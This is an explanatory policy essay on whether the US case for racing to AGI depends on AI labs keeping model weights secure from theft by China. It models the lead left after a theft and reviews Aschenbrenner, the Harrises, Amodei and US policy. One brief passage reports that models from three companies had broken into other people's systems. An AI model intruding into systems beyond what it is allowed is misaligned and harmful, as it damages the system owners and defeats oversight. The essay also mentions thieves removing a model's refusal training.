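# The case for racing to AGI and its assumption that AI labs can keep their model weights secure

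## Model weights, frontier labs and what a lead is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. The effort to build it is led by a handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek trail them.

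Some American strategists argue that the United States should get to AGI as fast as it can, because being first, or staying ahead, will decide the country's security. This race-to-lead argument assumes that the United States can keep a lead over China once it has one. But a lab's work produces a file of model weights, which anyone who gets into the right machine can copy.

### Why a model that cost billions fits on a hard drive

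A modern AI model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and produces the next token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights, has the model attempt a prediction or a task, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the attempt. It repeats this process over an enormous body of material. Nearly everything the trained model can do comes from its weights. RAND (2024), a study by an American research organisation of how to protect weights, supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. It treats weights as the combined product of all the expensive inputs to a model: computing power, data and research.

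The size of the file depends on how many weights the model has and how many bits each one uses, not on the cost of training. Engineers choose the number of weights before the main training run begins, and further training changes their values without adding more.

Kimi K3 is a useful example because its details are public. Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone may download the weights. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they should take up about 1.4 terabytes. The software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual download size as 1.56 terabytes. The difference probably comes from parts of the model that use more bits per number. Either size fits on an ordinary external drive. The American labs do not publish the sizes of their closed models, but RAND assumed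 in 2024 that frontier models already took up terabytes and would grow.

AI companies spend most of their research and development computing budget on working out what to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and similar work. The same calculation, based on stock-market filings from two smaller Chinese companies, puts the share spent on final runs at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. Spending has grown since 2024. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third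 quarter of 2026 alone, though that figure covers all uses, not just developing new models. Someone who steals a model's weights therefore avoids paying for both the final training run and the much more expensive research that preceded it.

### What a thief still needs

According to RAND, using a model's weights file also requires computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan that specifies which numbers to multiply together.

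Keeping the architecture secret looks like a weak barrier to using stolen weights. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and RAND thinks an attacker might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

Chips are a more serious matter, though much depends on how many copies of the model the thief wants to run. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, lists eight of Nvidia's B300 chips as the easiest way to run Kimi K3. The model barely fits on those eight chips, which make up a single server. With Nvidia's B200 chips, it needs at least sixteen. Any state can get a few servers, but one installation can serve only a limited number of users at once. A government that wanted to use the stolen model across its whole economy would need thousands of these installations.

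Engineers belong on the list too, although RAND omits them. The vLLM developers had Kimi K3's published architecture and some of Moonshot's code to work from, but they still had to redesign how their program stores and reuses intermediate results and write new low-level routines for the model's unusual layers. They had it running on the day the weights came out. Someone who stole a closed model would have no such help unless they also stole the lab's software for running it. Getting the stolen model running would probably take a competent team weeks or months, which is a much smaller obstacle than training a frontier model.

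A thief also runs the stolen model outside the lab's monitoring, and can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*. Thiergart co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI data centres against states.

### Weights, algorithmic secrets and distillation

Stealing a frontier lab's weights is only one way for a rival to acquire its capabilities. The rival can also try to obtain the lab's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how for training models more cheaply or making them more capable. Or it can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the lab's model. This transfers abilities without access to the weights.

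Stolen weights and stolen secrets bring different kinds of gain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, explains the difference roughly as follows. Stolen weights give the thief a working capability at once, with no research of their own, but they are for a single model that becomes outdated. A stolen technique gives the thief nothing to run, but it can improve every model they train from then on, provided they have the chips, data and engineers. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more helpful. A rival that had learned of this method before its inventors published it would have gained a way to make all its later models far more usable.

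Such know-how can greatly reduce the computing power a lab needs. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A rival that is short of chips has an obvious interest in reductions of that size.

Secrets are also much harder to protect than weights. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and watch for terabytes of data leaving them. A good idea may be only a few lines of code, and the people who use it can remember it. The two categories overlap a little, because anyone who has the weights can work out some of the lab's methods from them.

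A customer, or someone posing as many customers, can distill a model without a break-in by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models in this way, and Denain and Wu cite this case as one way that followers catch up cheaply. Distillation works only on models that a lab lets outsiders use. RAND lists it among the ways to attack weights, since the attacker ends up with something that mimics them. For judging the race, it makes more sense to treat distillation and weight theft separately, because a lab could keep its weights secure and still have its model's abilities copied through its own product.

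### How long a lead is

A lead is the number of months the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Researchers can't measure this directly because it lies in the future, but they can measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The two figures match only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to get from one level to the other.

Even the backward-looking figure depends on the yardstick. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of capability, and on that index the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The distance is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. One plausible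 reason is that public questions find their way into training data, by design or by accident, and flatter the models that have seen them. If that is what is going on, the longer figure is the better guide. (Open against closed is also not quite the same comparison as China against the United States, though the best open-weight models are Chinese.)

All of these figures describe models that the public can use. A lab may finish a model months before it sells access to it, and may never release some models at all. Suppose that an American lab holds each new model back for six months, while its Chinese rival releases every model the day it is ready. If the rival's public model matches the American one four months after the American release, the public lead is four months. The real lead is ten. More generally:

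real lead = public lead + the leader's holding time − the follower's holding time

The correction can go either way, because a follower that keeps its best work secret makes the leader look further ahead than it is. Outsiders do not know precisely how long either lab holds its models back, so a published lead is at best a rough guide to the one that strategists care about. Secrecy also stops rivals from distilling a model, since nobody outside the lab can query it, but somebody could still break into the server that holds its weights and steal them.

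### Why the months may come to matter more

Strategists who want to race think even a six-month lead could decide the security of nations. Most of them expect the lead to become more valuable when AI research becomes automated, meaning that AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. Each improved model is then better at research, which speeds up work on the next one.

A rough calculation shows why this could matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, on top of the threefold gain from algorithms. Automated researchers would presumably speed up algorithmic progress first, since new chips need factories and new data centres need electricity. If they tripled the overall pace of progress, a leader six months ahead would make eighteen months' worth of progress, at the old rate, before the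 follower had automated anything. If the follower later sped up just as much, the lead would still be six months on the calendar, but the gap in capability would be three times as large as before.

Thiergart calls this the snowball point, and thinks a leading project sabotaged at that point might never recover. She does not claim to know whether the fatal delay would be days, weeks or months. She was concerned about a rival slowing the leader down, but the same reasoning applies to a rival that catches up through theft. The labs are aiming for this point. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that "closing the loop" of self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

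The size of the acceleration is much less certain. If, as Denain and Wu's figures suggest, about nine-tenths of a lab's research computing goes to things other than final training runs, and a good part of that is experiments, then a large staff of automated researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. This shortage of chips would favour whichever side has more of them, and it might keep the acceleration well below the threefold speed-up in the example.

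Still, if the strategists are even roughly right, stolen weights could give a rival more than a chatbot. With the weights of a model that does AI research, the rival could run the same automated researchers as the leader, in as many copies as its chips allow.

### The five security levels

RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, graded by operational capacity from OC1 to OC5.

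- SL1 will likely stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack targets at random.
- SL2 will likely stop most professional hackers who put in moderate effort and take whatever opportunity comes up.
- SL3 will likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 will likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, of a kind that the top cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred times a year.
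- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND chose its wording with some care, weakening "likely" to "plausibly" for SL5, the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps "plausibly" and describes the attackers at that level as having expertise years ahead of anything public. "State-proof security" is convenient shorthand for SL5, but it means a high chance of defeating a state's best effort, not certainty.

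China is one of the states that SL5 is meant to defend against, and if AGI is as valuable as proponents of racing to lead say, stealing it would deserve top priority in Beijing. How much, then, does the case for racing depend on labs keeping their weights secure?

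## The case for a sprint and its security premise

The fullest public case for a sprint is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It covers a good deal besides China, but the strategic argument comes down to five premises. (The numbering is not his.)

1. AGI is near. In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner thought it a real possibility within three or four years, perhaps as early as 2027.
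2. It will be militarily decisive. Once AI systems can do AI research, he expects them to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, and he expects superintelligence to settle any military contest between states.
3. The United States is ahead of China.
4. A healthy lead buys time for safety. A country with a rival close behind it can't afford to stop and check whether its systems are under control.
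5. The United States can keep the lead.

He concludes from these that the United States has to reach AGI first, and that the effort will end up as something close to a government project.

Some of the premises require a longer lead than others. Aschenbrenner writes that even a few months' lead on superintelligence could mean a decisive military advantage, but he wants a year or two for safety. By his account, then, a country could have enough of a lead to win without having the time he wants for safety.

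America is still ahead, as he claimed, but by much less than he expected. He thought American labs would by default be years ahead if they could defend their secrets. The public lead over open-weight models is now four to ten months, depending on the test. The secrets may have leaked, as he warned, or Chinese labs may have distilled American models or worked out the methods themselves. A leak would support his argument, but if Chinese researchers found the same methods independently, there was less to protect than he thought.

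### "Lock Down the Labs"

Aschenbrenner addresses the assumption of lab security explicitly in a chapter called "Lock Down the Labs". He writes that the investment, industrial effort and talent will count for nothing if China can simply steal the model weights or the key algorithmic secrets, and he considers the secrets the more urgent worry. If the labs can't keep their weights secure, he writes, "we're just building AGI for the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

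He most fears the theft of a model that can automate AI research, just before its owners use it to build something much better. Even if China had been far behind, it could then start its own automated research at once, and he thinks any American lead would vanish. Stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of the year before, would have gained China little by comparison. So he said that weights did not matter much yet, but that the work of protecting them had to start immediately, because he thought the necessary buildings and hardware would take years.

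Aschenbrenner thought the labs of 2024 could barely keep out amateurs, let alone keep a lead. He treats security as a condition that has to be met, with the government's help, before the models become valuable enough for China to make an all-out effort to steal them. Evidence that the labs are insecure therefore doesn't refute him. A critic would have to show that nobody can meet the condition in time, or that meeting it would require giving up more than the lead is worth.

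He takes some comfort that Beijing had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean, so American security "only" had to stay ahead of Chinese espionage as it intensified. That is easier than stopping China's best effort from the first day. But this is in some tension with the rest of his programme, because a publicly argued American national effort to build a decisive weapon is the sort of thing that would convince Beijing to make the labs its top target. Following his advice to race would therefore leave Washington less time to follow his advice about security.

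### Is security worth the delay?

Vetting staff, restricting access to information and isolating networks all slow research, so a lab that takes these measures may lose the race. Aschenbrenner replies that this objection confuses one lab's interests with the country's. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown on its own loses ground to its American competitors. If they all accept it, the country keeps 90% of its research pace as a lead over China, which he thinks is clearly better than having everything stolen and keeping no lead. He adds that the government will eventually impose strict security, probably in alarm and on the verge of superintelligence, and that labs that had tightened security gradually would then lose less time than labs that had to do everything at once.

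The point about competition between companies seems right, and it explains why a lab might leave its security weaker than even its own staff would want for the country's sake.

The comparison of 90% with nothing omits the length of the initial lead, which makes it look more one-sided than it is. Suppose that perfect security slows American labs by 10% for two years, that China's pace does not change, and that a theft at the end of that time would eliminate the whole lead. Security would then shorten the lead by 2.4 months.

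- If the United States started two years ahead, 2.4 months is a tenth of the lead. Security is worth having if the chance of theft without it is above 10%.
- If it started six months ahead, 2.4 months is 40% of the lead, and the chance of theft without security has to be above 40%.
- If it started six months ahead and security costs 25% of the labs' speed, the delay uses up the entire lead and there is nothing left to protect.

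Someone who believes, as Aschenbrenner did, that theft is close to certain without better security would still accept the bargain in the second case. But his 10% is an illustration, not an estimate. The measures he lists include data centres with no outside connection, researchers working in sealed government-style rooms and several people signing off before any code runs. Those could easily slow a lab by more than a tenth. His reply is convincing for the long lead he expected in 2024, but much less so for the lead outsiders can measure now.

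### Would America stay ahead after a leak?

Some people accept that secrets or weights will leak but think American labs would stay ahead by being faster at everything else. Aschenbrenner disagrees, partly because China might be able to build more. He imagines a cluster of chips drawing 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of the electricity the United States generates, and thinks China could build it much more easily. China might also take fewer precautions. With equally good models, more power and less caution, it might win outright.

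His other main answer is that even if the United States wins, the size of its lead matters. A lead of one to two years gives "a reasonable margin to get safety right" and to get through the unstable period around superintelligence. A lead of one to two months means an arms race in which neither side dares to pause, and he thinks the risk of self-destruction is greatest in that case. Russia, Iran and North Korea also have capable hackers, so a lab with weak security is exposed to them as well as to China.

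This second answer concedes that the United States might still reach AGI first even if China stole copies of its models. But the United States would lose the time to be careful, which was a large part of the reason for wanting a lead.

The answer about building capacity is more open to dispute. Aschenbrenner worries that China will have enough electricity and chips to make full use of what it steals. Other supporters of an American lead think China will be short of chips for years, and that this shortage is what gives the United States its lead. The two sides disagree about how much damage a theft would do, but they agree on almost everything else, including the military stakes.

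### The view that there is no lead yet

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues the security premise at greater length than Aschenbrenner does. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI and national security consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on it and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at the top labs.

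Like advocates of a race, they think superintelligence could give whoever builds and controls it a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. But they believe that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and that until somebody secures the labs "there is no lead for us to lose". Part of their reasoning is that American intelligence agencies may not legally spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies face no such restriction, so at any given moment Beijing may know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. A breakthrough in San Francisco could therefore strengthen China's security services before America's.

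National security professionals have described how a race might end under current conditions. An American lab gets close to superintelligence, and China notices. China steals what it needs to reproduce the work, sabotages the lab in a way it can deny, and gives the stolen material to its own companies to finish. In this scenario, a lab that rushed to be first would have done China's research for it.

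Much of the Harrises' evidence that labs are insecure comes from unnamed sources. Lab insiders told them that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and one researcher repeated a joke among his colleagues that theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab. The Harrises also point to OpenAI's dismissal of Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he had written an internal memo criticising its security. They cite public incidents too. Chinese hackers sent booby-trapped emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets, and a state-backed group got hold of a Microsoft cryptographic key. These incidents show that China is trying to steal from American technology companies and sometimes succeeds, but none of them is a theft of a frontier model's weights.

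Taken literally, the claim that there is no lead is also hard to reconcile with what Chinese companies sell. If China had been receiving every American model as it was finished, and had enough chips to run them, Chinese products would probably be as good as American ones, or nearly as good. They have stayed months behind. Chinese intelligence may keep what it steals secret, since an obvious copy released publicly would reveal the theft. The spies may also be getting documents and code but no weights.

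The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the United States has a lead but will keep it only until China thinks it worth a serious effort to take. The United States could therefore lose its lead just when it matters most. This weaker claim still supports most of the Harrises' argument. They recommend building new data centres with security designed in from the start, whether or not the government launches a national project, and they warn that the necessary parts take years to arrive.

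The Harrises also want the project tied to offensive counterintelligence to disrupt rival projects abroad. A country can keep its lead by slowing its rivals as well as by protecting its own work. But China can reason the same way, and the Harrises think American data centres are badly exposed to sabotage.

### A Manhattan Project without the fences

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress on China, made its top recommendation that Congress establish and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to and acquire an AGI capability. As part of this, it called for Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which moves them to the front of the queue at American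 manufacturers.

Both measures are about speed. The recommendation includes nothing about preventing China from obtaining the resulting AGI, so the security premise is missing. Harris and Harris count the Commission's recommendation among the growing calls for government involvement "in securing frontier AI research", which seems to overstate how much it addresses security.

Perhaps the Commission assumed that any Manhattan Project would be secret. The original had guards, censors and code names, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The United States had the bomb to itself for four years, partly because a bomb design, unlike a file of model weights, is not the finished product. The Soviets still had to build reactors and make plutonium.

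### Amodei's coalition and the chips

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a different case for staying ahead in a series of essays. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if temporary, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use this AI to achieve military superiority while offering a share of the benefits to countries that joined, until the holdouts had more to gain from joining than from competing.

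"On DeepSeek and Export Controls" (January 2025) explains how limiting China's access to chips could give the United States and its allies a lasting lead. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips to make and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, the world would have two AI superpowers. If it could not, the United States and its allies would lead alone for at least a while, and they might keep that lead once AI research became automated. In "The Urgency of Interpretability" (April 2025), he added a safety argument. Well-enforced export controls could give democracies perhaps a year's lead, and they could use some of it to learn to see what happens inside their models before building more powerful ones.

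Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei argues that a lead would allow time for safety work, but his argument is about chips. He discusses smuggling, but only of chips. None of the three essays argues that the labs can keep a state from stealing their model weights.

He seems to have considered theft. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to set up channels for intelligence agencies to share threat information with the labs, and to work with them on stronger security standards for data centres. But none of the three essays mentions that a rival a year behind in chips might still have a stolen copy of the best model.

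### The race as official policy

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance in AI in which the prize is mainly industrial. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Most of the plan therefore covers electricity, permits for data centres, the adoption of AI in government and industry, and exports of American chips and models to friendly countries.

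The plan directs the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and the intelligence agencies to work with leading AI developers to protect the companies' innovations from hackers and insiders. It also calls for new technical standards for high-security data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. But those data centres are for military and intelligence work, and the plan justifies them on the grounds that AI will handle the government's most sensitive data. It does not require the same protection for the private clusters where the labs train and store their best models. The plan also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which is a reasonable way to win users but makes no sense for a model whose value depends on the rival not having it.

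On 19 September 2026, President Trump went further, at least in name, by announcing an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, the military branch Congress created in his first term. Pantazi (2026), in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*, reported that he gave few details about what it would do, its budget or where in the government it would sit. He said the government would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth and would use existing criminal and civil law to look for bad behaviour. A new branch of the armed forces would need an act of Congress, according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026).

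No such branch followed. Instead, a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI, came on 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as making industry self-regulation Washington's answer to a run of safety failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control: monitoring inside the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. These are meant to catch dangerous abilities and to stop models from breaking into other people's systems, as models from three of the signatories had recently done. Mascellino's account of the four layers doesn't mention preventing outsiders from stealing the models.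 An auditor might well notice that a lab's weights are poorly protected, but the accord creates no legal duty to fix the problem.

The AI Force appears to have become a task force. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) identifies Clayton as its leader, and Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the director of the federal personnel office as co-leaders. Its job, in Trump's words, is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". This mandate directs officials to act on the argument for racing to lead, but as announced it does not include protecting the labs from spies.

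The force could still take on the job. Clayton oversees the agencies that know most about Chinese espionage, and the Pentagon's research chief would be an obvious choice to set standards for secure data centres. In July 2026, former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

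### Which versions fail if China can steal the weights

The simplest case for a sprint is that the first country to build superintelligence wins. If its model is stolen, this holds only if the country does something irreversible with the model in the weeks or months before the thief has a copy running. If turning superintelligence into military power takes a year or more, because factories and weapons have to be built, then a theft in the first week removes most of the advantage. If it takes a few days, the theft comes too late. The theft Aschenbrenner fears, just before the automated research begins, would be worse for the leader than either of these, since the thief would then start from almost the same point.

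The argument that a lead gives a lab time for safety work depends even more on security. To use the time this way, the lab has to study the very powerful model it already has instead of rushing to build the next one. Meanwhile, the weights sit on its servers, and its rival knows roughly what is there. If the chance of a successful theft is 5% a month, a lab that hurries through this period in two months runs a risk of about 10%, while one that takes a year to be careful runs a risk of about 46%. A cautious leader therefore needs considerably better security than a reckless one, and both Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the leader to be cautious.

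A lead in chips survives the theft of model weights better. If China has the weights but a tenth of the computing power, it can run far fewer copies, and the number of copies matters a great deal for most economic and scientific purposes. Amodei's argument therefore doesn't need perfect security, provided that export controls work and Aschenbrenner is wrong about China's ability to build. But it doesn't cover tasks for which a handful of copies is enough. Designing a biological weapon or finding a way into an enemy's network might need only a few servers, which any state can get.

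The industrial case in the AI Action Plan hardly depends on keeping model weights secure. A thief who takes a model doesn't get its customers, its data centres or the software other companies have built around it, and the United States might even strengthen its position by giving some models away. But the industrial case is also a weak reason to sprint, because countries compete over markets and standards for decades, and being three months late with a particular model would rarely decide the outcome. It supports building power stations and selling chips to allies, but gives little support to cutting corners to reach AGI first.

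A supporter of racing could also argue for a sprint without claiming that it would give the United States a lead. If China is going to build AGI anyway, a United States that races with insecure labs will at least have AGI too, which is better than being behind. This is probably the best defence of a sprint for somebody who has given up on security. It requires that Chinese labs could build AGI without American work, and Harris and Harris do consider them genuine contenders even without espionage. To the extent that Chinese labs depend on stolen American work, racing would help China build AGI sooner.

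## What a stolen copy does to a lead

How much sooner depends on what the thief can do with the file, and how fast.

### From stolen file to working rival

Suppose Chinese intelligence copies the weights of the best model at an American lab. Chinese engineers would first need weeks or months to get it running, and longer if they had to adapt it to the mix of older, smuggled and domestic chips that Chinese companies use.

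The thief would probably use the model first for jobs that need only a few copies, since spreading it across ministries and companies takes many more servers and more time.

A thief can also build on the stolen model. Engineers can train it further on their own data or have it write training material for their next model. If it is good enough at research, they can set thousands of copies to work on improving AI. Running the stolen model brings the thief up to a level the leader has already reached. Building on it may also change how fast the thief progresses afterward, and most of the disagreement about theft is about how much.

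The leader keeps improving its models in the meantime, so the thief starts to fall behind from the day of the theft unless it can steal the next version too.

### A formula for the residual lead

The residual lead is what remains of the lead once the thief has the stolen model running. A simple formula gives a rough idea of its size. The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates.

Call the lead before the theft *L*. Suppose the stolen model is *a* months behind the leader's best, and the thief needs *d* months to put it to work. The leader was at the stolen model's level *a* months before the theft, and the thief gets there *d* months after it, so the thief ends up *a* + *d* months behind. If *a* + *d* is larger than *L*, the thief would have done better without stealing anything and the lead stays as it was. So:

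residual lead = the smaller of *L* and *a* + *d*

If *p* is the probability of a theft, the lead that the leader can expect on average is:

expected lead = (1 − *p*) × *L* + *p* × (the smaller of *L* and *a* + *d*)

The table takes *a* and *d* as one month each and *p* as 50%.

| Lead before the theft | Lead after the theft | Months lost | Expected lead at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 | 2.5 months |
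| 6 months | 2 months | 4 | 4 months |
| 10 months | 2 months | 8 | 6 months |
| 18 months | 2 months | 16 | 10 months |

The lead after a theft is the same whether the leader started 3 months ahead or 18, so the larger the lead, the more months of it a theft destroys. If the risk of theft is 50%, each month a country adds to its lead by racing adds only half a month to the lead it can expect to keep.

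Better security is worth much more to a country with a long lead. Cutting the risk of theft from 50% to 40% adds 1.6 months to the expected lead of a country that is 18 months ahead. To gain as much by speed alone, it would have to get another 3.2 months ahead. For a country that is 3 months ahead, the same cut in risk adds about three days. The reason to care about theft is therefore very strong if the American lead is years long, as Aschenbrenner expected, but surprisingly weak if it is three months, at least until AI research becomes automated.

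A country that is 18 months ahead and faces a 50% risk of theft will have a lead of either 18 months or 2, not the average of 10. If the safety work it wants to do takes a year, it has an even chance of being able to finish.

Imperfect security can still help by raising *a* or *d*. A lab that can't protect every copy of every model might keep its newest one on a few closely guarded machines, so that a thief gets one that is six months old. With *a* at six and *d* at three, a lead of 18 months falls to 9 instead of 2. This will be hard to keep up if the lab also uses its newest model to do its research. A footnote in *Situational Awareness* points out that labs will want to run automated researchers on the machines that serve customers, because those far outnumber the machines used for training. Aschenbrenner worries that labs will protect them less well. A thief who got into them could take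 the latest model, which would bring *a* close to zero.

### The lead outsiders can measure

*L* was about three months at the most recent measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, 29 days earlier. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops, so any single reading depends a good deal on its date.

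The gap looks wider for hacking, which matters more to a government than most abilities do. In an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months that summer in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10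 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, since he used different tests and a different model.

AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. That month, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. The open model GLM-5.3 matched that jump fairly soon. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model had strong abilities of the same kind.

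These figures, together with the four to ten months from broader tests, put the public lead between three and ten months. By the formula above, the United States would then lose between one and eight months of its lead to a theft. That range is too wide to support a firm conclusion, and uncertainty about unreleased models makes it wider.

Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores earlier with private models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders, so a leader's holding time is not always zero. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who thinks it "quite possible" that the Chinese also have very good private models and calls it arrogant to assume otherwise. The same article reports that David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead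 at six to nine months. Sacks may have seen intelligence that outsiders haven't, but the article doesn't give his method.

Secrecy also changes how much of the lead a theft would erase. Suppose the public lead is three months, American labs hold each model back for six, and Chinese labs hold nothing back. The real lead is then nine months. If a thief needs a month to get a stolen model running, stealing the released model leaves them seven months behind. Stealing the newest model from the lab's internal servers leaves them one month behind, with a better model than any American company is selling.

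### Two years and three labs

A probability of theft means little without a time period. One commenter discussing the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* defined state-proof security as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort fails to steal the weights within two years. The commenter thought RAND's SL5 roughly matched this definition.

At 85%, the middle of that range, a lab with this level of security has a 15% chance of losing its model in two years and a 28% chance in four. But the United States has at least three labs near the frontier. If each has an 85% chance of keeping its model secure for two years, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%, so the chance that at least one loses its model is about 39%. That chance is 27% if each lab has a 90% chance of keeping its model secure and 49% if each has an 80%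 chance. Over four years, the 39% becomes 62%.

The risks aren't independent. The labs buy many of the same chips and rent from some of the same cloud companies, so a flaw in shared equipment could expose all of them at once. If each lab's own risk stays the same, this overlap makes it less likely that at least one lab loses its model, but more likely that several do. In the extreme case, where a flaw exposes either every lab or none, the chance that at least one loses its model is only 15%. A spy service can also concentrate on the weakest lab, and the labs are unlikely to be equally good at security.

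Which lab loses its model matters less than one might hope. Suppose the best American lab has perfect security, but another American lab two months behind it has poor security. If China steals the second lab's model and gets it running in a month, China is three months behind the best lab. If the United States had been 18 months ahead, the theft would have cut its lead by 15 months.

All this assumes that each lab can reach an 85% chance of keeping its model secure. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion, who had worked in formal security, thought nobody could protect a file in daily use that well for two years, even if stealing it were a top priority only for China's spies and not for the whole Chinese state. If each lab has a 50% chance instead, the chance that at least one of the three loses its model is 87.5%.

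Sources can also define the same security level differently. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) counts a lab as meeting a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating the matching attacker's attempt to take the weights in under two months. Although this sounds stricter than 85%, the lab has only a 54% chance of lasting two years if the attacker can try again every two months and each attempt is independent.

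### The reply that chips decide

Many supporters of racing would answer that the value of a stolen model depends on how many chips the thief has. A thief with few chips can run the copy but can't do the experiments needed to improve it at the leader's pace, so the leader soon pulls ahead again.

The formula can take account of this. If the thief moves at a fraction *s* of the leader's speed once the stolen model is running, then after *t* months:

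lead = *a* + *d* + (1 − *s*) × *t*

If the thief advances at half the leader's speed, a 2-month lead grows to 8 months in a year. The thief is then at the level the leader had reached 8 months earlier, and at its own pace would need 16 months to reach the leader's current level. If this is right, the leader can recover from a single theft and only needs to prevent frequent ones.

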